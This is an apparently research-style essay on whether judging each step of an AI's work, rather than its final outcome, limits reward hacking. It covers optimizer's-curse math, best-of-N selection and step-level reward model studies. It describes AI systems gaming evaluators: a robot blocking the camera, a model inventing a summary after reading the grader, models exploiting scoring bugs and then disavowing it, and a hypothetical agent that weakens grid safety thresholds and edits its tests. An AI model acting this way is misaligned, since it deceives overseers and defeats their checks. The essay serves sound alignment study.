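# Does judging each step, instead of the final outcome, limit how far an AI can exploit its evaluator?

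## Outcome judgements, step judgements and how an evaluator is fooled

In process supervision, an evaluator scores each step of an AI system's work, such as a line of reasoning, a message or an action on a computer. In outcome supervision, it scores only the final result. Both methods can be used to train a system or to choose among its outputs. The evaluator may be a person, a trained model or a fixed rule. Except in simple games, where the rules determine who has won, the evaluator makes mistakes, and a system that learns from its scores can learn to exploit them. Some researchers think that judging steps leaves less room for this, while others think the evaluator will just make exploitable mistakes about steps instead of outcomes.

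### How training uses a score

In reinforcement learning a system (the agent) acts, the evaluator returns a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. The algorithm normally looks past the next reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write what ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes at step i as the reward for the present action plus the expected rewards after it:

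r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ], summed over the later steps j = i+1, …, T

Here, s is the situation at a step, a is the action, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks distant rewards. Even if an action earns no immediate reward, training can reinforce it for what it makes possible later, which may be good work or a chance to mislead the evaluator. Under pure outcome supervision, every reward except the last is zero, so all the earlier actions get their credit from the final reward.

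The reward often comes from a model of a person's judgement instead of from the person. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a joint project with DeepMind in which a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The algorithm fitted a reward function to those choices and trained a simulated robot to maximise it. The person spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, and the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours, most of which no human watched.

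The same method produced a robot that fooled its judges. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be holding it. The developers had to add thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

This is reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. The words "if they understood it" matter because the people rating the robot's clips did approve at the time. Farquhar and colleagues also single out multi-step reward hacking, in which the high score requires at least two steps together. An early step can then spoil the evaluation of a later one.

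Language models do the same with cruder evaluators. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a folder of small tasks, one of which was to summarize an article whose file was empty. They told the models in the prompt that a program would check loosely for an answer to every task in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the file was empty, read the scoring program, and made up a summary. Every frontier model they tested gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of their eight settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with additional reinforcement learning on reasoning did so between 32% and 170% more often than its predecessor.

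The problem isn't simply that models misread what people want, either. The testing organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had exploited bugs in its scoring code but disavowed that sort of cheating when asked.

### A literature review, judged two ways

The program that accepted the invented summary looked only at the finished file. Someone reading the model's actions in order would have come across the empty file first. How much it helps to read the steps depends on the task. In a 2022 essay, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, gave the useful example of finding out whether iron supplements would help or harm a particular person.

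Their reviewer first defines the question (what kind of iron, what benefit, what would settle the decision) and searches for candidate papers. The reviewer then checks whether each study addresses the question in a similar population, is a randomized controlled trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has a tolerable risk of bias. The reviewer discards studies that fail any of these tests and summarizes the rest. If none are left, the reviewer relaxes the question and searches again.

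An outcome evaluator sees only the final recommendation, in this case whether to take the iron supplement. It can score that answer by how good it looks or by what happens to the person who follows it, and people use "outcome" for both. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Ought, points out that the difference hardly mattered for most of what language models did at the time, since the text was the product. The difference matters a great deal for advice about iron. One person's health a year later depends on much besides the supplement, so in practice the evaluator falls back on whether the answer reads well.

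A step evaluator instead checks whether the search terms fit the question, whether a paper the system labelled a randomized trial is one, and whether the summary leaves out the study that found harm. Reppert and colleagues used this approach on a related task, extracting the placebo from reports of medical trials. When an answer was wrong, they checked whether the model had picked the wrong passage or misread the right one, then repaired the step that had failed. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65%. However, they had the correct answers throughout, so this is weak evidence about questions whose answers nobody knows.

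Stuhlmüller and Byun care most about those questions. They list forecasts over decades (the long-term consequences of vaccines, for example), public policy, institutional planning and research on AI alignment. Gathering outcome data for these is, in their words, "somewhere between expensive and impossible". A company can find out in half an hour whether a video kept someone watching, but scoring a thirty-year forecast takes thirty years. A step evaluator can start today if someone can break the long task into short ones that make sense on their own, an approach known as factored cognition.

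Stuhlmüller and Byun treat the two kinds of supervision as ends of a spectrum. Near the outcome end they put MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. One of its three networks has the name "dynamics network", which suggests a readable model of how the game unfolds. But training tuned all three together for expected reward, and the network need not contain anything of the sort. At the process end is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan. They had no record of earlier telescopes like it to go on. The essay works through three software cases in between:

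| System | Outcome-based | In between | Process-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Tune the whole retriever to users' ratings | Keep the process-based design, but fit a few weights to users' ratings | Split "is this result trustworthy?" into smaller questions and train a module for each |
| Question answering | Train one network from question to answer | Keep the stages, but learn whichever search queries lead to highly rated final answers | Train separate stages for queries, extracts and summaries on human examples or feedback |
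| Business adviser | Train on returns and other long-term results | Imitate human choices, but let an opaque predictor of long-term results decide between similar ones | Imitate actions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools for checking them |

They expected most real systems to fall somewhere between process-based and outcome-based. Even a strictly process-based design has neural networks inside its modules, and training shapes the inside of each network in whatever way makes the whole network perform well. Uesato and colleagues in 2022, and then OpenAI in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, applied a narrower version of the idea by scoring each step of a solution to a mathematics problem.

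### Safety by construction

The essay's case for safety begins with the problem that no one knows how to specify an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them". Developers therefore train on proxies, which do not fully separate what seems good from what is good.

The next premise is that as AI systems become more capable, more optimization goes into raising scores on those proxies. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution raises a score more easily than honest work does, some system will eventually do it.

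Suppose instead that people understood the role of every component in a system, and that each component was there either because of an argument that it would fill its role well or because something else that people understood had built it for that role. Nobody would have selected the components for their effect on a final score, so there would be no outcome measure to game. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction", but they conclude only that such a system may be able to avoid the failure.

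The robot hand and the made-up summary are small instances of the first two premises. The argument is weakest on the alternative, judging each step, because feedback on a step is also a score. Reppert and colleagues describe two ways to supervise a process. The model can imitate the steps humans take, or it can earn reward for steps that humans endorse. The argument fits imitation fairly well, because a model that only imitates has no score to push up. But a model that earns reward step by step has many small evaluations to push up instead of one large one, so the argument needs a further reason to think the small ones are harder to game.

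Stuhlmüller and Byun do give part of a reason. They want to limit how much opaque computation happens inside any one component, and how much unreadable information passes between components, so that a model has less room to build up knowledge its overseers lack. Restricting the system's design in this way is separate from scoring its steps, and a developer could do either without the other.

Ivan Vendrov, replying to the essay, questioned whether understanding each part of a system means understanding the whole. If he knew that a system was optimized for a particular outcome in a particular environment, he would expect to predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. Inputs that break the optimized system are probably also easier to generate automatically, which makes them easier to guard against. If so, scarce human supervision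 might be better spent on specifying the outcome more carefully. Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that end-to-end training will almost always win on any single metric.

### The optimizer's curse

Any imperfect score is likely to cause trouble, even if it is right on average, because choosing the option with the highest score favours whichever one has been most inflated by error. *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) gives the example of a charity choosing between two programmes. Programme A would save 350 lives and programme B 400, but the analysts overestimate A by 100 and B by 10, so their estimates are 450 and 410. The charity picks A, expecting to save 450 lives, and saves 350.

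Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With thirty options, the highest averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The average rises because more options mean more chances of a large positive error, and picking the highest estimate tends to select an option with such an error.

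The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, when the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse lies in excessive optimism, and that picking the top score may still be a perfectly good decision. Uneven errors, however, are enough to make the decision itself worse. In a simulation by titotal, 15 options had errors four times as large as those of 15 others, while the true values came from the same distribution. Selection favoured the badly measured group, which had the top estimate 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring that group saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing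 the top estimate overall.

AI developers use the same procedure, called best-of-N selection, when they sample N candidate outputs and keep the one the evaluator scores highest. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. They worry about the case where quality rises and then falls while the evaluator's score keeps rising. Quality can also improve steadily, and which of these happens depends on how the score relates to true quality.

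Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, observed this in a simulated robot arm. They planted errors in the simulator that scores candidate movements, then compared the top-scoring movement's score with the score an accurate simulator would have given it. On a task of placing a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the top movement's predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while its accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Over all 60 task cases, however, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0%. Selecting with an error-free evaluator would have raised them to 49.8%.

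Even when the researchers threw out every movement that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, the number of decisions that picked an actually unsafe movement still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The arm carried out each winning movement for only five control steps before choosing again, so the curse can occur even when each unit of work is short.

An agent in training searches more thoroughly than a draw of 75 samples does. If an evaluator's error earns the agent reward once, the agent can exploit it again. The error may also be systematic. For example, a scoring program that never reads the summary is wrong in the same way every time.

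### The claim and the counterclaim

The claim is that an agent can find fewer high-scoring errors when its evaluator judges short pieces of work, each in terms the evaluator understands. A long scheme that nobody could follow would have to look right at every step, and the agent would no longer be rewarded for the final outcome.

The counterclaim is that the same fallible evaluator scores every step, so training on those scores teaches the agent to make each step look good, whether or not it is. Steven Byrnes wrote in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* that, seen this way, the name "process-based" is "almost a shell game". But Byrnes came to accept that Holden Karnofsky's variant, in which no training signal depends on an action's real-world consequences, solves part of the problem.

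## How the size of the judged unit changes the search for errors

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, that an agent aiming at high evaluations will search for inputs that fool its evaluator. He calls such an agent a grader-optimizer, but he doesn't claim that every agent trained with an evaluator becomes one.

Suppose developers want diamonds. They build an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, and an agent that wants to propose the plan with the highest prediction. A plan can score well because it would produce a lot of diamonds or because it confuses the evaluator, and the agent has no reason to prefer the first kind. If the most confusing plan has the highest score, the agent wants to propose that one. It can do this without tampering with the evaluator. Even if the evaluation were whatever Albert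 Einstein would think of the plan after long reflection, the agent would look for plans that would mislead him.

Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could give him a desire to work hard, or a desire to do whatever she would rate as working hard. At first, both versions of the boy behave the same. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates plans a little higher when they involve the teacher, so the boy who wants high ratings starts to hang around the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover a meaningless scribble that makes his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who wants to work hard can also be wrong about what hard work is, but he doesn't search for such errors.

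If judging a plan is easier than inventing one, a good evaluator should be able to stay ahead of the agent. Turner thinks this advantage disappears once the agent knows how the evaluator works and designs its plans around that. He was about 95% confident that developers will not train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that any planner relies on some model to tell good plans from tricks, so the argument depends on a quantitative prediction about how often the evaluator fails to detect a trick.

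Turner accepts that the optimizer's curse varies in severity. Someone choosing between three research projects may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, without terrible consequences. The curse is worst for an agent that searches over every possible plan.

### Judging actions instead of plans

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that searches over much less, because it chooses one action at a time. This approval-directed agent, which he called Arthur, estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after thinking about it at length. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating, then does the same for the next one.

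Arthur, an agent whose actions Hugh rates, can make decisions no better than the weaker of the two would make. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good and passes over a brilliant move that Hugh would dismiss. Christiano hoped that, in return for this limit, failures would be milder. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it aggressively and hide the problem.

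One reader of the proposal argued that if Arthur had a perfect simulation of Hugh and enough computing power to show it every option, he would find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving. Another reader replied that this happens only if Hugh approves whole sequences. If Hugh rates one action at a time, Arthur can find only single actions that mislead Hugh, though this reader conceded that a long enough search will still find some. Christiano had likewise said that Hugh might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and that an agent that maximizes Hugh's approval might find that action and take it.

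Turner nevertheless put approval-directed agents on his list of designs to abandon, though he conceded that they search over actions, and there are exponentially fewer possible actions than plans. He expects the problem of misleading inputs to be fairly mild if the agent has only about ten actions. If an action can be as complex as three paragraphs of English, he expects that some would seriously mislead the overseer and that a smart agent would find them.

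### Counting plans and judgements

Turner's concession depends on there being far fewer options to judge step by step than possible plans. An agent that picks one of b options at each of T steps has b^T possible plans, but an evaluator that judges the options as they come up makes only T × b judgements. With ten options per step, five steps give 100,000 plans and 50 judgements, while twenty steps give 10^20 plans and 200 judgements.

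If an evaluator misjudges one plan in 10,000, it will misjudge about ten out of 100,000, and an agent that searches all the plans will find those ten. In the best case for judging steps, an evaluator with the same error rate makes only 50 judgements and has a 0.5% chance of making any mistake.

However, the 50 judgements belong to a single run. Whether an option is good at the fourth step depends on what the agent did in the first three, so over many runs the evaluator may face 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 different judgements, more than the number of plans. An agent in training repeats its tasks many times and can come across errors that no single run would reveal.

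The count also takes b, the number of options per step, as given. Even if a writer had only two acceptable choices for each of 300 words, there would be about 2 × 10^90 versions of the passage. That single step would have far more versions to search than the entire five-step plan with ten options per step. Cutting a task into steps therefore does little to shrink the search space if each step is still a page of prose.

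Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turned the worry about large spaces into a theorem. Their evaluator scores outcomes only, and their agent knows its environment well enough to choose whatever policy has the highest expected score. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. A safe evaluator must therefore give its top score to something acceptable whichever set of outcomes turns out to be reachable. Roughly, they proved that

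information the evaluator needs ≥ (1/p) × information needed to pick out one safe outcome

Here, p is the average chance, across possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most reachable outcome if it tried. When p is tiny, the evaluator needs a long list of fallbacks. One example is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. By one estimate, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the evaluator might need millions or billions of outcomes.

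The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives the evaluator no information about the value of any other. A second version lets the evaluator generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. A real evaluator might generalize much better, in which case we could conclude little about it from the bound. Marklund and colleagues contrast objectives that score outcomes with those that score actions directly, such as imitating people. Their theorem doesn't apply to objectives that score actions, so it gives a reason to worry about outcome judgements but doesn't prove that action judgements are safe.

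They also proved that even an evaluator with very little information can be useful if the agent optimizes for it gently enough. So how hard the agent searches matters, as well as how large a space it searches.

### Five steps with ten candidates each

If a solution has five steps and an evaluator scores ten equally good candidates for each step, any difference in scores within a step is the evaluator's error. If these errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the highest-scored of the ten candidates has an average error of 1.54s. Picking the highest-scored candidate at all five steps therefore gives a total error of about 7.7s on average.

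Suppose the evaluator instead scores all 100,000 plans that can be assembled from those 50 candidates. If a plan's error is the sum of its step errors, the highest-scored plan consists of the highest-scored candidate at each step. This is the same plan that judging each step would select, so the error is again 7.7s, even though the search covered 2,000 times as many options.

Searching over complete plans would find new errors if errors attached to combinations of steps, as when two steps that look harmless separately mislead the evaluator about the result together. If each complete plan has its own independent error with the same total variance, 5s², the standard deviation is 2.24s, and the highest of 100,000 such errors averages 4.38 standard deviations, or about 9.8s. An evaluator that scores only steps avoids these errors, and the agent gains about a fifth less from the evaluator's errors.

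Outcome supervision usually means sampling complete solutions and keeping the best one, rather than scoring every possible combination of steps. Sampling ten five-step solutions takes 50 sampled steps, the same number as sampling ten candidates for each of five steps. If the evaluator's error on each step has standard deviation s, and these errors are independent and add up, each solution's error has a standard deviation of 2.24s, and the highest of ten averages about 3.4s. Selecting at every step accumulates more than twice as much error. It accumulates less only if steps are so much easier to judge that the error per step falls below about 45% of s. This threshold is 1/√T for T steps, so with twenty steps the error would have to fall below about 22% of s.

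This comparison depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the evaluator overrates a confident tone, and some solutions are confident throughout. The five errors in a solution are then all in the same direction, their sum has a standard deviation of 5s, and the best of ten complete solutions also has a total error of 7.7s.

Selecting at every step also selects more strongly for true quality. If the candidates' true values vary as much as the evaluator's errors do, half of every gain in score is a gain in true quality. Step selection then gains 5.4s in true quality and 5.4s in error, while choosing the best of ten complete solutions gains 2.4s in each. In this case, step selection is the better choice for someone who only wants a better solution, even though its score overstates the result by more.

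### Measuring how hard a method selects

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely each output is after selection with how likely it was before:

KL = E[ ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

The divergence, measured in nats, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs of the system with selection, where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model produces output y and π(y) is the probability that the system with selection produces it. If selection made every output the system still produces e (about 2.7) times as likely as before, the divergence would be one nat.

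For best-of-N selection, the standard formula is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

One choice among ten comes to 1.4 nats, so five such choices come to 7.0. A developer would need about 3,000 complete solutions to reach 7.0 nats with a single choice among them.

| Method of selection | Steps sampled | Error collected | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 complete solutions | 50 | 3.4s | 1.4 nats |
| Best of 10 at each of five steps | 50 | 7.7s | 7.0 nats |
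| Best of 3,000 complete solutions | 15,000 | 7.9s | 7.0 nats |
| Best of 100,000 combinations, each with its own error | 50 | 9.8s | 10.5 nats |

At equal divergence, selecting steps and selecting complete solutions lead to almost the same error, but selecting steps requires only 50 sampled steps instead of 15,000. In this example, the main effect of step selection is to reduce the sampling needed for a hard search. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about selecting text block by block, which generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with an N ten times smaller.

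They also proved that the standard formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. It is accurate when each output is so unlikely that samples rarely repeat, as with long passages of text. For a model with just two equally likely outputs, the formula's value grows without limit as N increases, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), its value when the system always gives the better answer.

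The same reasoning supports Turner's concession about small sets of actions. If an agent starts with ten equally likely actions, selection can't move it more than ln 10, or 2.3 nats, at one step. The 300-word passage with two choices per word has a ceiling of 208 nats. Drawing samples will never get near that ceiling, but reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can move it much further.

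### Reward models under pressure

In the five-step example, true quality never falls as selection gets stronger, but with learned evaluators it sometimes does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models and measured how the larger model's scores for those answers changed.

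The true score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted it with two curves:

- best-of-N selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The first term gives the early improvement and β controls the decline. For best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose this curve after seeing results for N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, then tested it with N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data generally helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Optimizing a larger language model against the same reward model did not bring the decline on sooner, as the true score peaked at almost the same divergence for the 6-billion-parameter model as for the one with 1.2 billion.

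Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline. With such errors, each gain in score divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances, as in the five-step example, so the true score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers that are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

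Step judgements might help with this kind of error, because choosing among ten candidates at each step moves the text only 1.4 nats from what the model would have written anyway. The evaluator would seldom see a very strange step. But the small shifts add up over the solution, and an evaluator that favors length could make every step longer. Gao and colleagues didn't test step judgements, and they warn against using divergence to compare optimization methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N to produce both the improvement and the decline. Two methods that each move a model by 7.0 nats may therefore exploit its evaluator to different degrees.

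The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average improvement obeys

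improvement ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

More selection can't be relied on to improve quality, and may start to exploit the evaluator, once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), where K is the divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

One experiment varied the amount of data, M, from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and three smaller reward models, of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, as the evaluators. Each evaluator selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The best true score that this selection could reach grew with the square root of ln M. That fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the preference labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when noise changed a third of the labels.

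The half of the bound that involves K assumes only that the quantity is normally distributed, so it also limits how much error can build up through selection. In the five-step example, the limit at 7.0 nats is 8.4s, whether selection happens at every step or once at the end. Both methods in the table come close to this limit.

The half that involves M is less encouraging, because the divergence that an evaluator can support grows only with the logarithm of its data. Having 500 times as many comparisons adds about 6 nats. If a developer labels all five steps of every solution instead of the solution as a whole, the evaluator gets five times as many labels, which add 1.6 nats. But choosing at every step instead of once uses another 5.6, so the extra labels add less than the extra search uses. This may be too pessimistic, because the theorem treats each response as a single item. If an evaluator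 can learn to judge each step on its own, it faces five separate choices of 1.4 nats, which any reasonable amount of data would support.

More recent work on best-of-N selection has found that the decline does not always occur and can be avoided. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that standard best-of-N still shows the rise and fall, while a more pessimistic way of scoring the candidates keeps improving as N grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found the decline on some datasets but not others, and attributes the difference to whether correct or incorrect responses dominate the highest scores. An evaluator that makes many mistakes but gives them middling scores can therefore avoid the decline under heavy selection, even where a more accurate evaluator fails because its few mistakes get the highest scores.

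## Step-level reward models: what they gained and how they were fooled

The five-step example assumed the size of the evaluator's errors. To measure those errors, researchers need a task where they can tell good steps from bad ones. Most have chosen mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line.

### From human labels to a score

To build a step-level reward model, developers first have a language model write solutions one line at a time. People read the lines in order and mark each one right or wrong. Developers then train a second model to predict those marks. This model is given the problem and the solution so far, and estimates the probability that the latest line is correct. To choose among several solutions to the same problem, developers combine each solution's line probabilities into one score, for example by multiplying them, and keep the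 solution with the highest score. An outcome reward model takes the same text as input, but its training labels record only whether the final answer was right.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind built both kinds of model and tested them on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers measured final-answer error, the share of problems the system gets wrong, and reasoning error, the share of correctly answered problems where human raters found at least one wrong step.

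One problem asks how many masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained only on final answers calculated that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get 12. The answer is right, so the solution gets full marks when only the outcome is judged.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
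|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training against the outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
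| Imitation, then training against the step model | Step model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When a majority vote chose the answers, a system trained on final answers got almost as many right as one trained to imitate human solutions, but the reasoning behind its right answers was wrong nearly twice as often. Replacing the vote with an outcome reward model cut the imitating system's rate of wrong reasoning behind right answers from 11.4% to 4.4%. A step-level reward model cut it to 3.5%, but the raters disagreed so often that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, so the difference between the two reward models means little.

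The outcome model did this well because it had partly learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They also warn that mathematics is a favourable case. A wrong step in a calculation usually spoils the answer, whereas in other work a bad step, such as manipulating a user, may help earn a high rating. On these problems a step evaluator and an outcome evaluator reward nearly the same things, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks where they would disagree.

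### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (the MATH collection of competition questions) and far more labels. Labelers knew the correct final answer and marked each line as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for lines that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative line. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

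The researchers chose most of these solutions because they were hard to judge. In each of ten rounds, they looked for solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current step model, sent those to the labelers, and retrained the model on the results. In effect, they searched for inputs that fooled the evaluator and then corrected it. In smaller experiments, labels on solutions picked this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions picked at random.

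In the main test, Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and had each model pick the one it scored highest. The step model's picks were correct 78.2% of the time. The outcome model did only slightly better than a majority vote, although its training set was about ten times as large. The step model led at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased. They also tested 234 problems from exams too recent for GPT-4 to have seen, with 100 solutions to each. The step model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the outcome model was less accurate than the majority vote.

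OpenAI took the widening gap as a sign that the step model is much more reliable. Picking the best of 1,860 solutions applies about 6.5 nats of selection, nearly as much as the 7.0 nats in the five-step example. The widening gap is consistent with the narrowing claim. If a step model has fewer errors for a larger search to find, its choices should stay reliable as N grows, and its lead over the outcome model should increase.

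But the gap could also widen without exploitation. When there is only one solution to pick, any two evaluators perform equally. As the number of solutions grows, the more accurate evaluator does increasingly better than the other, even if neither has a systematic weakness. A fall in accuracy is better evidence of exploitation, and Lightman and colleagues found a small one. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome model's accuracy decreased slightly as N grew, so the extra solutions must have included wrong ones that it scored above the right ones. The step model's accuracy held steady on the same solutions.

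The step model still made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The step model accepted a solution that counted five favourable cases out of 30. The correct count is ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either.

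Because the two large models had been trained on different data, Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large step model in place of human labelers. One series learned from step labels, another from the large model's label for the whole solution, and a third from checks of the final answer. Step labels produced the best evaluator at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels worked better than answer checks, probably because answer checks also reward solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

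In all of these tests, the evaluators chose among the same complete solutions, so judging each step did not shrink the search. The step model won because it was more accurate, and Lightman and colleagues think this was because its labels showed where each solution went wrong. They did not use either evaluator to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### Searching one step at a time

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, tried PRM800K with one of Google's PaLM 2 models in place of GPT-4. They found that a step model trained on those labels was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N selection. They guess that labels on GPT-4's solutions did not carry over to solutions in another model's style. If so, the robustness that Lightman and colleagues observed may hold only for the model whose solutions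 people had labelled.

Snell and colleagues therefore trained a new step model on automatically generated labels for PaLM 2's own solutions. They compared best-of-N with beam search, which uses the evaluator while the solutions are being written. In one version, beam search samples N candidates for the first step, keeps the highest-scoring quarter, samples four continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are finished.

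With few samples, beam search clearly beat best-of-N, but as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, the advantage shrank and often reversed. The reversal came from the easier problems, where beam search became less accurate with more samples and best-of-N did not. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. On moderately hard problems beam search remained better throughout, and on the hardest neither method helped much. Snell and colleagues explain that the evaluator is already mostly right about easy problems, so further search mainly exploits its flaws. On harder problems, search is needed to find a correct solution.

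They also tried a more powerful method that wrote up to three further steps before scoring each candidate. It generally did worst for the amount of compute it used, partly because the lookahead used up samples. The results fit the five-step example, where choosing at every step was the more intensive search. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) connects the problem to the optimizer's curse, since every round of a beam search keeps the highest-scored candidates. On this view, the best-of-N experiments by Gao and colleagues are one-step beam searches.

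It may also be unnecessary to judge every step. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varied how much text a model wrote between judgements, with beam search and best-of-N as special cases. Adapting this interval improved accuracy by up to 3.1% over beam search and 3.6% over best-of-N, with less than half the computation.

Snell and colleagues also compared their step model with an outcome model trained from the same base model. Like Lightman and colleagues, they found that the step model's lead grew with N. But they scored each solution only by the step model's judgement of its last line, so the step model was working as an outcome model during scoring. They suggest that the step labels may have helped mainly by teaching the model useful features during training. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit of step labels while judging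 only complete solutions, and that benefit would not be evidence that short units are harder to exploit.

### What a step model responds to

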